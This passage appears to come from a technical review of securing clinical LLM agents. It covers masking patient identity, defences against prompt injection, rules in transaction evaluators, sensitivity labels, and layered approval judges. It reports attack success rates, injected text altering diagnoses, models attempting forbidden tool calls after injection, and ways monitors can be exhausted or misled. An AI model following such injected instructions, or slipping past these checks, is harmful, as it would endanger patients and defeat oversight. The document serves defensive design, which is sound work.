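The standard does not apply to the message to Mrs Hale's family doctor, because the message is a disclosure for treatment. The search inside the hospital is a use, and the treatment exception covers only disclosures and requests, so the hospital's limits for each role apply to the search. A model provider that processes her results under contract is not treating her, so the standard appears to cover what the hospital sends to the provider.

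Bellucci and colleagues write that MedCP returns "only the minimum necessary results". This describes a design aim, because UCSF had already de-identified the data by the Privacy Rule's Safe Harbor method, and properly de-identified data fall outside the rule. Safe Harbor requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, including names and any date about the person more exact than a year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

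### Pseudonyms and the obfuscation membrane

When a task needs one person's record, a developer can hide the patient's identity and keep the clinical content. A trusted component replaces "Mrs Hale" with a token such as Patient-A7, keeps the table that links the two, and restores the name when the executor runs an approved transaction. It has to mask the specialist's typed request as well as the record, because the request usually contains the name. The token should last only one session, because a permanent token would let the model provider connect every conversation about the same patient. The evaluator has to check the restored identity, because if a conversation concerns two patients and the model writes the wrong token, that token is still valid and leads to the wrong chart.

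A symbolic reference also hides the content from the model. The model receives a label such as RESULT-1, which it can put in a message, and the executor replaces the label with the value just before sending. Mrs Hale's potassium results could reach her doctor this way without passing through the model.

He and Yu state a formal condition for masking. Their general design places an "obfuscation membrane" between the true state of a cloud system and the model. The membrane replaces account numbers and network addresses with short-lived tokens such as Node-A7x and preserves the map of which machine depends on which. In their notation, S_id is the identifying part of the state, S_struct is the structural part, and Ŝ is the version that the model receives. The membrane must satisfy

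I(S_id; Ŝ) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, seeing the masked version doesn't help anyone guess the patient's identity. The membrane should preserve as much of the structure as it can while keeping I at zero, because the model needs the structure to reason.

He and Yu assume the condition in their proof, so the proof does not show that any particular masking method satisfies it. They add that the condition holds in practice only if no outside information reintroduces the identity. Their experiments used simulated cloud operations and did not measure how much information about identity leaked.

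Patient records make the condition very hard to meet. In an invented hospital with 200,000 patients, eight have Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder that can damage the kidneys. Only one of the eight received a kidney transplant on 14 March 2023. The membrane removes her name, number and address and passes on a record for "Patient-A7" with her disease, the transplant date and her latest blood results. Before seeing this record, an observer has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing whose it is. The disease raises the chance to 1 in 8, and the transplant date makes it a certainty. Singling out one patient among 200,000 takes about 17.6 bits of information, of which the disease supplies 14.6 and the date the other 3.

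The observer needs some outside knowledge, such as the hospital's operating list or a local newspaper story about the transplant. He and Yu assume the observer has no such knowledge, but a clinic cannot make that assumption.

The difficulty does not depend on the invented numbers. If the masked version preserves the whole structure, it reveals at least as much about identity as the structure does:

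I(S_id; Ŝ) ≥ I(S_id; S_struct)

The left side can then be zero only if the clinical facts are unrelated to who the patient is. In a real hospital they are related, so the membrane must either discard some clinical facts or leak some information about identity. Low mutual information also does not guarantee that every patient is protected, because it is an average over all patients. One fully identified patient among 200,000 adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Counting how many people match each record is more useful.

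In *PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a local model handles emergency department cases, asks stronger remote models for advice, and decides which facts to send them. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could compare those facts with a register of 205,504 emergency patients. In one example, facts from the consultations narrowed the register to nine people.

When the local model was Granite 4.2 8B with no special training, the attacker could narrow the patient down to ten or fewer people in 74 per cent of cases. When the attacker linked a patient's visits, it could do this for at least 91 per cent of patients. Wang and colleagues then trained the local model with a penalty for messages that could identify the patient, and let it reuse earlier advice. Both percentages fell to zero, and accuracy rose by up to 15.8 percentage points. Few real attackers hold a complete register,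 so the high percentages apply to a severe case, but they still show that removing names gives little protection when the remaining facts are specific.

For the transplant patient, the trusted component could replace the date with "more than three years ago" and keep the intervals between later events, which are often enough to answer a clinical question. It could also replace "Fabry disease" with "inherited kidney disease", but the model could not then advise on treating Fabry disease. If the task depends on the identifying fact, a model inside the hospital is the safer choice.

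### What a result may influence

Masking patient identifiers limits what the model can reveal, but it does not make injected instructions less effective. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues address this with six design patterns, all based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Each pattern makes the system somewhat less flexible. The paper works through how the patterns would apply to ten applications, two of them in health care, but does not test the patterns experimentally.

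In the *action-selector* pattern, the model translates a request into one of a few prepared actions and never sees what the action returns, so the results cannot influence it. For example, if a patient writes to a clinic's website that she cannot come on Tuesday, the model selects the action that opens the rebooking page, and nothing in her chart can affect that choice. The limitation is that the website can do only what its developers planned for.

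The *plan-then-execute* pattern lets the model read results only after it has fixed the list of tool calls. For Mrs Hale, the plan would contain one search for potassium results and one message to her family doctor. If a comment on a result contains injected text, that text cannot add another message, nor can it redirect the planned one if the plan already contains the address. But the model writes the message after reading the comment, so the injected text can still alter the body, for instance by changing a potassium value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own example, where an assistant emails a calendar to the user's manager. An evaluator that checks only the function and the recipient would allow the altered message. The executor can prevent much of this tampering by inserting the results itself, and the specialist can read any remaining free text before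 the message is sent.

In the *code-then-execute* pattern, the plan is a computer program, so it can contain conditions and repetition. A model could write a program that fetches the latest potassium result for everyone on tomorrow's dialysis list and adds each patient above 6.0 mmol/L to a nurse's worklist. Ordinary code makes the comparison, and no model reads the results. The software that runs the program can also attach a sensitivity label to each value. However, if the program calls a model to rewrite text, words injected into that text can alter the output, as they can under a fixed plan.

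The *map-reduce* pattern keeps documents from influencing one another. A kidney unit with 60 new referral letters could give each letter to a separate model and ask whether the patient is on dialysis, allowing only yes or no as an answer. Ordinary code would then sort the letters by answer. An instruction hidden in one letter could put that letter in the wrong pile, but it could not affect the other 59.

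In the *dual LLM* pattern, a privileged model plans the work and requests tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a symbolic reference, a label that the privileged model can use without seeing the text it stands for. Suppose the family doctor's address appears only in a scanned letter. The quarantined model extracts the address, the software stores it as ADDRESS-1, and the privileged model proposes a message to ADDRESS-1. Instructions in the letter cannot reach the privileged model, but the address could still be false. The evaluator therefore has to check the address after the software substitutes it for the label, for example against the hospital's directory of practices.

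The *context-minimisation* pattern removes the user's own words once the model no longer needs them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss two health care examples, and both use this pattern. In one, a model summarises a patient's symptoms and queries a database or a doctor. The system deletes the patient's message before the model writes the reply, so instructions in the message cannot influence the reply directly. Those instructions may survive in the summary, so the strictest version records the symptoms in a form with no free text.

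The other example is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by showing passages from the official leaflet. The user's wording can still influence which passages it finds, so it could leave out the contraindications even though all the text it shows comes from the leaflet.

### One agent or several

The six patterns protect the choice of actions better than the content of a reply. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) found the same imbalance when comparing two designs of an application that writes reports on hospital visits, including those for Covid-19.

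In the original design, one agent had all the data and tools. The user's browser held the data for the prompt, so a logged-in user could read and change that data outside the database's access controls. All requests also shared one conversation, so text in one user's request could bring up another patient's report.

Kearns replaced this agent with four. A router, which receives no patient data, selects the agents for the report. A search agent retrieves the patient's record. An X-ray agent looks for similar images and runs Covid-Net, a program that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays, but has no access to the patient's personal details. A fourth agent writes the report. The server now builds the prompts, each agent handles a single call and keeps no history, and a policy file lists the tools that each agent may call. Two further checks screen the request before the agents run and their output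 afterwards.

Both designs ran with five small, inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The patient records were synthetic and the X-rays came from a public dataset. Kearns generated 800 reports to measure accuracy and made 500 attack attempts. The attacks used 20 scenarios for each of three routes: request data in the browser, free-text fields in the patient's record, and notes attached to reference X-rays.

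| Attack attempts | Success with one agent | Success with partitioned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Through notes on reference X-rays | 31% | 10% |
| Through free-text clinical fields | 42% | 25% |
| Through request data in the browser | 59% | Route removed |
| To disclose data, misuse tools or replace the report* | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| To change the diagnosis through free-text fields* | 76.7% | 73.3% |

\* These rows regroup attempts from the first two rows by their goal.

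The new design nearly stopped the attacks that needed something outside the report task. Seven attempts disclosed patient records in the old design, and none did in the new one. In six trials, the model still tried a forbidden tool call and the policy file blocked it. These trials directly support putting the check outside the model, because the model had already followed the injected text.

The new design did little to stop attacks on the diagnosis, which account for 32 of the 35 attempts that succeeded against it. The agent that writes the report has to read the clinical notes, so partitioning cannot prevent it from reading false statements in them. The most persistent injected texts looked like instructions from a clinician with authority over the case. A report with a changed diagnosis also looks like any other report, so a reader has little reason to question it.

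Accuracy rose from 72.5 to 86.5 per cent. To count as accurate, a report had to use the right tools, fill in every required field, contain nothing invented and represent the Covid-19 results correctly. The median time per report rose by 5 to 72 seconds, depending on the model and the type of report. The cost per report rose by at most 20 per cent for four of the models, and by 51 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano on Covid-19 reports.

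The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from dividing the data, because Kearns changed many things at once. A single agent could also have had server-built prompts and separate conversations. The new design stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded before. The policy file accounts for six of these and the screening of requests for at most six more, which leaves 31 that Kearns could not attribute to any one control. The proper comparison would be a single agent with the other protections, which Kearns names as the next experiment.

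There are other reasons for caution. Kearns wrote and scored the attacks alone, knowing which design had produced each result. Kearns also ran each scenario only once per model and did not adapt any of the attacks to the finished defences. The contrast between disclosure and diagnosis is exploratory because Kearns sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing the results, though it is large and fits how the system works.

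To address the altered diagnoses, Kearns also proposes that the application write Covid-Net's probability into the report after the model has finished, so that injected text could not change it. The application would then compare the model's wording with that value and flag any disagreement for review. Kearns has not tested this proposal, which applies the idea of a symbolic reference to a clinical finding. It could protect only values that come from a trusted program or instrument. If a diagnosis depends on the written history alone, the application has no second value to compare it with.

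## Writing the rules for each transaction

The evaluator has to decide on every transaction the model proposes, no matter how little patient data the model receives. The evaluator's rules can only cover transactions that somebody has thought of, so the people writing them first need a complete list of transactions.

### Listing the transactions

A map of the system's components is a good place to start. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) maps a typical healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application handles user sessions, and a healthcare platform holds the records. An orchestrator plans tasks, calls tools and stores intermediate results. The language model does the reasoning, and outside resources, such as translators and medical knowledge bases, supply information. The paper treats every flow of data between these components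 as a possible route for an attack.

A developer can list the transactions from the same flows by following each line that leaves the orchestrator and writing down the reads, writes and messages it carries. Queries to outside resources are easy to miss. For example, a request to translate a discharge letter sends the letter to another company, so it belongs on the list as a message even though it looks like a lookup.

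Nagaraja and Bahsi next built an attack-defense tree for each of three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them. Each tree branches from the goal into routes, each made up of preconditions that give the attacker a foothold and an execution step that exploits it. Defences attach to either part. The route most relevant to an evaluator is "orchestration errors", in which an attacker exploits a weakness such as unchecked shared memory to add a task or falsify a tool's answer.

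To compare routes, the study uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. Part of the score measures how easy a step is to exploit:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors represent how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to take part. An easy attack over the network scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. A route gets the lower of the scores for its preconditions and its execution step, because the harder part determines how easy the whole route is. Adding 3.60 for the harm to patients gives orchestration errors a total of 7.5.

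Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the score with controls on the execution step, including a list of permitted tasks, signed plans and a check on the order of tasks. They judged that these controls would make the attack more complex and require the attacker to have a user account. This lowered the factor for attack complexity to 0.44 and the factor for required privileges to 0.62, which reduced E to 1.62 and the total to 5.3. The total was also 5.3 when they protected all the preconditions instead, and when they did both.

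These figures are estimates. Nagaraja and Bahsi took the factors for each step from published flaws in comparable software and did not attack a running assistant, so the fall to 5.3 reflects their judgement about the controls. The scores also help little in choosing which route to deal with first, because 13 of the 15 score 7.5 before any defence. The trees are more useful for writing rules because they connect each defence to the step it obstructs. However, they concentrate on attackers, and an accidental mix-up between two patients called Mrs Hale fits only under "task mismanagement", a category that includes bugs. The rule writers therefore have to go through the list again and consider what an honest mistake could do at each point.

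### Sorting the list

How strict a rule should be depends on how sensitive the data is, whether the transaction is reversible, and who receives the result. A potassium value is less sensitive than a psychiatrist's note. The note may go to the psychiatrist's colleague on the ward but not to the patient's employer.

Reversibility is harder to judge. Fokou's OpenParallax copies a file before the agent changes or deletes it, so the user can restore the old version. It cannot recall a sent email, and Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. In a clinic, a doctor can delete a draft order without harm, but if someone withdraws a signed order, the pharmacy may already have dispensed the medicine. Disclosing a chart's contents is also permanent, even though reading the chart doesn't change the record.

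Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, propose a clinical version of such a sorted list. In their design, which they have not yet implemented, agents follow patients from before surgery to rehabilitation. Each tool has a scope (read, write or escalate) and an authorisation level that determines whether an agent may use it alone. Each agent has a fixed list of tools, and the system rejects any call outside that list, whatever justification the model generates.

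The paper's design requires a clinician's signature for every use of the tool that writes observations to the record, but elsewhere the paper allows an agent to log a routine observation for a stable patient without confirmation. Both positions are sensible. They conflict because the same tool records both routine readings and recommendations that could change a patient's care. A rule based only on the tool's name has to treat these alike, so the evaluator also needs the arguments passed to the tool.

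### The fields of a transaction

In He and Yu's general design, a proposal has four fields: the type of action, a token for the target, the parameters and the model's justification. Those may be enough for shutting down a server, but a clinical rule also depends on who is asking, about which patient and for what purpose. The table shows a fuller format for an invented request by a kidney specialist, Dr Osei, to renew a medicine for Margaret Hale. The test in the example, eGFR, estimates how well the kidneys filter the blood.

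| Field | Example | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read laboratory results | The model, choosing from a fixed list |
| Typed arguments | Test: eGFR; period: last 12 months | The model |
| Authenticated user | Dr Osei | The hospital's login system |
| Patient | 4471, Margaret Hale | The chart open in the session |
| Purpose | Medication renewal | The task Dr Osei started |
| Origin of each argument | Test: task definition; period: model | The software that assembles the transaction |

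A typed argument accepts only one kind of value, such as a date or a code from a list. CareConnect, an appointment-booking assistant, provides some evidence that this helps. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on invented conversations in which the assistant's model made 3,462 tool calls and chose the wrong tool or a wrong argument in 179 of them. The paper reports that format checks and comparisons with the system's stored data caught every error before it reached the database. This is a surprisingly good result, because some test conversations failed over phrases such as "next Friday", and a format check would accept the date of the wrong Friday.

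The evaluator should identify the user from the session's hospital login and the patient from its open chart. If the model supplied these identities, the evaluator would only be comparing one of the model's outputs with another. Injected text claiming to come from a different doctor could change the user, and one wrong digit could change the patient. If Dr Osei treats two patients called Mrs Hale, access rights would not catch the wrong digit, because she may open either chart. The open chart is the best available evidence of which patient she means.

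The model may still include a patient number in its arguments, and the evaluator should refuse the transaction if that number differs from the one in the session. Quietly correcting the number would be risky, because the other arguments may also belong to the wrong patient.

CareConnect puts the authenticated user's identity into the model's instructions. This protects the record only if the tools also take the identity from the login, and Hasan and colleagues do not specify whether the tools do so.

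Taking identity from the session removes the model's errors from these two fields, but not the clinician's. Dr Osei may have left the previous patient's chart open, or a colleague may be using her login. If she is comparing two patients, the session has to include both charts, and the evaluator can no longer tell when the model confuses them.

The purpose limits what even a legitimate user can retrieve. A medication renewal requires the list of current medicines and some test results, but usually not a psychiatrist's notes. The clinician's choice of task should set the purpose field, because a misled model could otherwise pick whichever purpose allows access to the most data.

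The origin of an argument matters because an email address from the hospital's directory deserves more trust than one from a scanned letter. The model cannot reliably report where it found a value, but software can track the origin of any value that the model passes by symbolic reference. A value that the model writes out itself gets the origin "model". A rule can accept that origin for the time period that a search covers and reject it for the dose of a medicine.

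### The policy half of the decision

He and Yu express the evaluator's decision as a function with two halves:

E(i, s, P) = E_policy(i, s, P) ∧ E_consistency(i, J, ŝ)

Here i is the proposed intent, s is the true state of the system, P is the set of policies, J is the model's justification and ŝ is the masked state the model received. Each half returns 1 or 0, and ∧ means both must return 1. The policy half applies written rules, and the consistency half compares J with the circumstances.

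The policy half uses the true state, including the identities that masking hides from the model. He and Yu's prototype applies its rules with the open-source program Open Policy Agent. For example, the rules limit the destruction of live systems and how many machines one action may affect. If the prototype cannot parse a proposal or complete a check, it denies the transaction.

He and Yu prove that every action the system executes corresponds to an intent that passed evaluation. This follows almost directly from their definition of the executor, which acts only when E equals 1, so the result is only as strong as its four assumptions:

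- The evaluator always gives the same decision for the same intent, state and policies. A clinical rule that depends on the time of day must therefore count the time as part of the state.
- An approved intent always produces the same concrete action. "Renew her usual tablets" would fail this test, because her usual tablets may change.
- Every change to the system goes through the executor.
- The evaluator has all the information it needs to judge whether an intent is correct and safe.

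The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy in a clinic. A patient's record may omit a painkiller she bought herself or a medicine another hospital prescribed. If a rule requires an interaction check against the recorded medicines, the transaction can pass even though the list is incomplete.

To test the prototype, He and Yu simulated 10,000 cloud operations, of which 2,500 were unsafe. The policy half blocked 2,325 of the unsafe operations, or 93 per cent. These would have directly violated fixed limits, for example by deleting an active production database. The other 175 broke no policy, and the consistency half rejected them. The rules worked as written on the researchers' own benchmark, but this gives little indication of how many unsafe clinical transactions a hospital's rules would cover, because many of those transactions look like ordinary work.

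### The order of the rules

Rules can conflict, so the evaluator needs to apply them in a fixed order. Fokou sorts the first tier of rules in Parallax into three groups. *Deny* rules come first and immediately block actions such as reading the folder that holds a user's login keys. *Verify* rules come next and send actions, including every command-line instruction, to a stricter check. *Allow* rules come last and immediately permit actions such as listing the files in the user's workspace. This order prevents a broad allow rule from permitting an action that a deny rule blocks.

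A typical policy has 50 to 200 rules, each matching a type of action and often a file location. A clinical policy would match the fields in the table above. It could deny any read from a chart that is not open in the session, verify any message containing free text, and allow a read of current medicines during a renewal.

Parallax sends actions that match no rule to its next tier, which looks for known attack patterns and runs a trained classifier. If neither detects a problem, the action goes ahead. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user may ask for almost anything, but it would be a poor choice for a clinic, because a search for the wrong patient's results contains no suspicious command or injected phrase for the next tier to find.

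A clinical assistant has a known list of transactions, so its evaluator can refuse anything that matches no rule. The evaluator should log each refusal for the rule writers to review. Some refusals will block legitimate transactions, especially in the first weeks, and the writers can then add the missing rules.

### Sensitivity labels

Rules for single transactions can miss a leak that takes several steps. Suppose the evaluator lets the model read a psychiatrist's note and later lets it send a message to a physiotherapist. Each transaction is acceptable alone, but the message may repeat the note. A sensitivity label connects the two steps by recording where the data may go.

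OpenParallax labels data as public, internal, confidential or restricted. The executor assigns the label when it reads the data, using the file's location, patterns in the content and the project's settings. The model cannot influence the label. If a later action would send restricted content to the network, the evaluator blocks it.

Four levels are too few for a clinic, because the same result may be suitable for one recipient and unsuitable for another. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, a general system that divides recipients into trusted, untrusted and unknown. It compares the label of the content c with the label of the destination d and releases the content if

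ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d)

The destination's label must be at least as restrictive as the content's. If the recipient is unknown, FlowSeal requires a further decision before it releases sensitive records. For example, Margaret Hale's family doctor could count as a trusted recipient for her kidney results, while a telephone number that first appears in a letter would be unknown.

The main difficulty begins when the model rewrites what it has read. If the note mentions sertraline, an antidepressant, a simple text comparison will find the name copied into a message but miss "the tablets for her mood". *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls both cases explicit propagation, because some of the data appears in the output, possibly in another form. In implicit propagation, the data influences what the model does without appearing in the output. For example, after reading the note, the model might book an appointment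 in the mental health building. The confirmation contains only a time and a place, but it could reveal the illness to a relative who reads it.

No reliable method exists for tracing which of the model's words derive from which input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that a system can currently assume only that the output carries every label of every input:

L(output) = L(input₁) ∪ L(input₂) ∪ … ∪ L(inputₙ)

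Once the model has read the psychiatrist's note, everything it writes in that session counts as psychiatric information, including directions to the car park. The paper calls this label explosion. The evaluator must then refuse harmless messages to the physiotherapist. If the developer instead labels only text that resembles the note, the evaluator may miss a paraphrase.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still describes this as an open problem. It suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about each input. These estimates could reduce false blocks, but they might also be wrong about an important message. The paper also leaves open how finely to divide the model's input, since a single record can mix sensitive and ordinary facts.

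Other systems avoid the problem by keeping labelled text away from the model that plans the work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that two general systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, use the dual LLM pattern to stop untrusted text from affecting the planner's label. The planner can then still propose actions that it could not propose in a contaminated session.

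*SPA* (2026), another general design, calculates labels for a whole plan before any of it runs. Each value has a confidentiality label, which limits who may receive it, and an integrity label, which records how trusted its source is. A step that combines several values takes the strictest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them, and it runs only if those labels satisfy the tool's policy. The output of a quarantined model inherits the labels of everything that model read, so rewriting the text does not remove them. A step that depends on a condition also inherits the condition's labels. For example, if the plan books the mental health building only when the psychiatrist's note mentions depression, the booking carries the note's labels. This deals with implicit propagation as long as the condition appears in the plan.

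A clinic can also make the cautious approach less restrictive by limiting each session to one patient and one purpose. All the text in Margaret Hale's session then carries her label, which is accurate, and the evaluator can allow messages to people entitled to her data. If the purpose is a medication renewal, the session never reads the psychiatrist's note. The method does not suit a task such as reviewing a whole ward, where the labels of 30 patients would combine. There, the executor would have to insert each patient's values by reference.

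### A medication renewal

The patients and hospital rules in this example are invented. Dr Osei has the chart of Margaret Hale, patient 4471, open and starts to renew her metformin. This diabetes medicine leaves the body through the kidneys, so doctors reduce or stop it when kidney function is poor. Dr Osei also treats Maureen Hale, patient 4417.

For each transaction, the evaluator checks that the action belongs to the renewal task and that Dr Osei's role permits it. It also checks that any patient number matches the session, that each argument has an acceptable origin and that the recipient may receive the data. In each of the last two columns of the table, only one detail differs from the intended transaction.

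| Transaction | Specific rule | Verdict as intended | With patient number 4417 | With a changed recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the patient | Return the name and date of birth from the open chart | Allow | Refuse | No recipient to change |
| 2. Read medicines | Return current medicines and doses, without notes | Allow | Refuse | No recipient to change |
| 3. Read kidney function | Return eGFR results from the last 12 months | Allow | Refuse | No recipient to change |
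| 4. Check interactions | Send only the medicine codes from transaction 2 to the approved drug database | Allow | Refuse, because the rule permits no patient number | Refuse |
| 5. Draft the order | Repeat the existing dose in an unsigned draft in Dr Osei's queue, after transactions 2 to 4 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| 6. Message the patient | Write only to the session patient's portal account, and escalate free text | Escalate | Refuse | Refuse |

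The interaction check is the only one of the first four transactions that sends data outside the hospital, so its rule restricts what is sent as well as where it goes. The database needs the medicine codes but not the patient's name. The codes must come by reference from the medicines the executor has just read. If the model supplied the codes itself, it could leave out a medicine or type the wrong code, and the check would return a reassuring answer about a different combination.

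For a draft order, the evaluator confirms that the model has already requested the patient's medicines, kidney results and interaction check. This rule is similar to the check on task order that Nagaraja and Bahsi include among their controls. The evaluator also compares the dose with the existing prescription. These rules establish that the draft repeats what Dr Osei's patient already takes, but they do not check whether metformin is still suitable. Dr Osei decides that when she signs.

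In the intended version, the evaluator escalates only the message. Dr Osei sees it first because the model wrote the text and nobody can take it back after Margaret Hale has read it. If the hospital used a fixed sentence instead, such as one saying that her renewal is waiting for a doctor's signature, the evaluator could allow the message without escalating it.

Suppose the model swaps two digits of the patient number in the third transaction and requests the kidney results of patient 4417. The request is well formed, the patient exists, and Dr Osei is allowed to read the results. An evaluator that checked only her access rights would allow it. The model could then receive Maureen's healthy results and draft an order for Margaret, whose kidneys may be failing. Comparing the request with the session catches the error before the executor reads anything.

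The error would be even harder to detect if the evaluator identified the patient from the model's proposals. If the model wrote 4417 in every transaction, the transactions would be consistent with each other, but the renewal would be for the wrong patient.

In the other variation, Margaret Hale's request for the renewal includes her daughter's email address, and the model addresses the message to it. The evaluator refuses the message because the rule permits only Margaret's own portal account. A looser rule that accepted any registered patient's account would also stop the email, but it would allow a message to Maureen's account. The evaluator applies deny rules before verify rules, so it refuses the wrong address without sending the text to Dr Osei for approval.

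Margaret may want her daughter to receive the message, in which case the refusal is a false block. The model might then propose changing Margaret's contact details. The rules for a medication renewal don't cover that change, so the evaluator refuses it too, and a staff member has to confirm the new address with Margaret separately.

### Rules on the user's words

CareConnect applies its main safety rules earlier, to what the patient types. Before a message reaches the model, a program checks it for English and Arabic patterns that indicate an emergency or a request for medical advice or a diagnosis. If it finds one, the system sends a prepared reply and does not run the model. Hasan and colleagues report that CareConnect handled 144 of 150 synthetic safety scenarios correctly, but they do not explain what went wrong in the other six.

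Such patterns can address a danger that transaction rules miss. A patient who writes that he has chest pain needs to be told to seek emergency care, but his message may not lead to any transaction. If the model instead offered him an appointment next week, the booking could satisfy every rule about users, patients and recipients.

The user's words are weak evidence of what the model will do next. A patient may write "Please renew my metformin", and the model may then open chart 4417 instead of the patient's own chart, 4471. A filter that matches patterns in the user's message also misses injected text that arrives later, in a record or a tool's output. Its patterns need a new version for each language, while a rule that compares two patient numbers works in all of them.

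CareConnect uses the patterns and also validates each tool call before running it. A clinic that let patients request renewals by chat would need both patterns that recognise an emergency in the patient's message and transaction rules that control access to the chart.

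## Deciding the cases the rules leave open

In the renewal example, the rule for messages checks the recipient and then hands the text to Dr Osei. Suppose she has asked the assistant to tell Margaret Hale that her renewal is waiting for a signature. The model instead writes that Hale's kidney result has fallen and that she should take half a tablet until the clinic calls. The user, patient, purpose and recipient are all correct, but whether the message may go out depends on its meaning, which a rule that compares fields cannot assess. The evaluator can pass such a transaction to a trained classifier, a second language model or a person to judge.

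### What each judge can decide

A classifier sorts an input into one of a few fixed categories and attaches a confidence score. One trained on enough messages with and without dosing advice could flag "take half a tablet", along with many wordings that no rule writer had thought of. It could not tell whether Dr Osei wanted to give that advice. A second language model could tell if it received her request, which asked only for a notice about a signature. But Dr Osei may know something that is in neither the request nor the record, for example that she told Margaret by telephone this morning to halve the dose.

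Fokou's Parallax uses the judges in that order, after its rules. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, however a request is worded. Each later judge takes more of the situation into account but is slower and less predictable. A clinic can keep this order with two changes. No later judge should be able to overturn a deny rule, and an irreversible transaction should go straight to a person if its rule leaves any doubt.

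How the verdicts combine matters as much as the order of the judges. If any judge can refuse a transaction, each extra judge catches more bad ones but adds some false blocks. If a later judge can release what an earlier one stopped, there are fewer false blocks but more bad transactions get through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the second arrangement. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and in auto mode a second model approves its riskier actions in place of the user. That model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders anything it flagged. Reconsidering cut false blocks on employees' ordinary work from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of dangerous actions it missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent, a figure based on only 52 real cases. A clinic might accept this trade-off for an appointment reminder,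 but it should not accept it for a message about a dose.

### Parallax's classifier, second model and human tier

Parallax's classifier tier has two programs, and either can block an action. One checks for 37 handwritten patterns, such as commands that delete whole folders. The other is DeBERTa, a small language model that Fokou trained further on about 16,000 texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. It labels each action as an injection or as safe. Parallax blocks the action if DeBERTa labels it an injection with a confidence of 0.85 or more, and sends it to the second model if the confidence is lower.

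Changing the threshold could not correct this classifier's main fault. When the classifier was switched on for every type of action in Fokou's tests, it blocked 14 legitimate actions, each with a confidence of 1.00, so no higher threshold would have released them. Fokou explains that the classifier was trained on attempts to manipulate a model but has to judge emails, file contents and web requests. By default, Parallax therefore skips the classifier for seven types of action, including sending an email, and passes them to the second model. A hospital that reused the same classifier would probably have similar trouble with clinical letters. It would need training examples from its own transactions, including ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

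The user has to download the classifier separately. If it is missing, Parallax shows a warning once per session and continues with the handwritten patterns alone. A clinical evaluator should refuse any transaction that needs a missing judge.

The second model is different from the agent's, and in Fokou's tests it was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It receives the type of action and its content, and is instructed to treat both as data. The request also contains a secret string that the model must repeat exactly, and Parallax blocks the action if the string is missing from the answer. This check detects injected text that makes the model abandon its task. It can miss text that misleads the model into approving the action, because the model can still repeat the string.

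Parallax allows the second model 100 calls a day by default. Fokou anticipates that an attacker might use up the allowance with doubtful requests and then submit a harmful one, and he relies on the rules and the classifier tier to keep the system safe after that. A clinic could also run out through normal use. Twelve clinicians who each renew 25 prescriptions a day, with one free-text message per renewal, would need 300 calls. Once the allowance is gone, the evaluator should refuse the remaining messages or send them to a person rather than let them through with less checking.

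If the second model cannot decide, Parallax asks the user through every connected channel at once and acts on the first answer. If nobody answers within 300 seconds, it refuses. It also limits how often it asks, so that a flood of harmless requests does not train the user to approve by reflex. Fokou tested this tier with 12 cases and scripted replies. Only four reached the simulated person, so the test shows that the mechanism works but does not measure how well people judge.

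An approval request should go only to the clinician who started the task or to a named deputy. Accepting the first answer works for a personal assistant with one user, but in a clinic it could let a receptionist with the right window open approve a change of dose. Refusing the request after five minutes without an answer is a safe default, but Dr Osei may be examining a patient during that time. If the request is refused this way, the system should keep the text as an unsent draft in her queue so that she loses no work.

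### What the second model may read

A second model that receives only the action and its content never reads the hostile letter that may have misled the agent, or the agent's reasons for trusting it, but it also often lacks the facts it needs. Three attacks got past Parallax's default settings, and Fokou attributes all three to this lack of context. One deleted a temporary file, another sent data to an address that looked like a validation service, and the third listed the computer's settings. Each could have been part of ordinary work. Similarly, a second model that receives only "take half a tablet until we call" cannot tell whether a doctor gave that instruction or the agent made it up.

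The half of He and Yu's evaluation function that goes beyond written policy is a consistency check, which uses the model's stated justification. If the model proposes shutting down a server because its processor is overloaded, but the monitoring data show a load of 15 per cent, the proposal fails the check. In the benchmark, the check rejected 175 proposals that the other half did not, including an emergency evacuation of a group of servers that the model justified by a critical temperature when the readings were normal.

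The formula requires the justification to match ŝ, the masked state that the model received, while the prototype checks it against current readings. The prototype's check is stronger, because comparing the justification with the model's own input would reveal that the model had misread a value, but not that the value it received was false or outdated.

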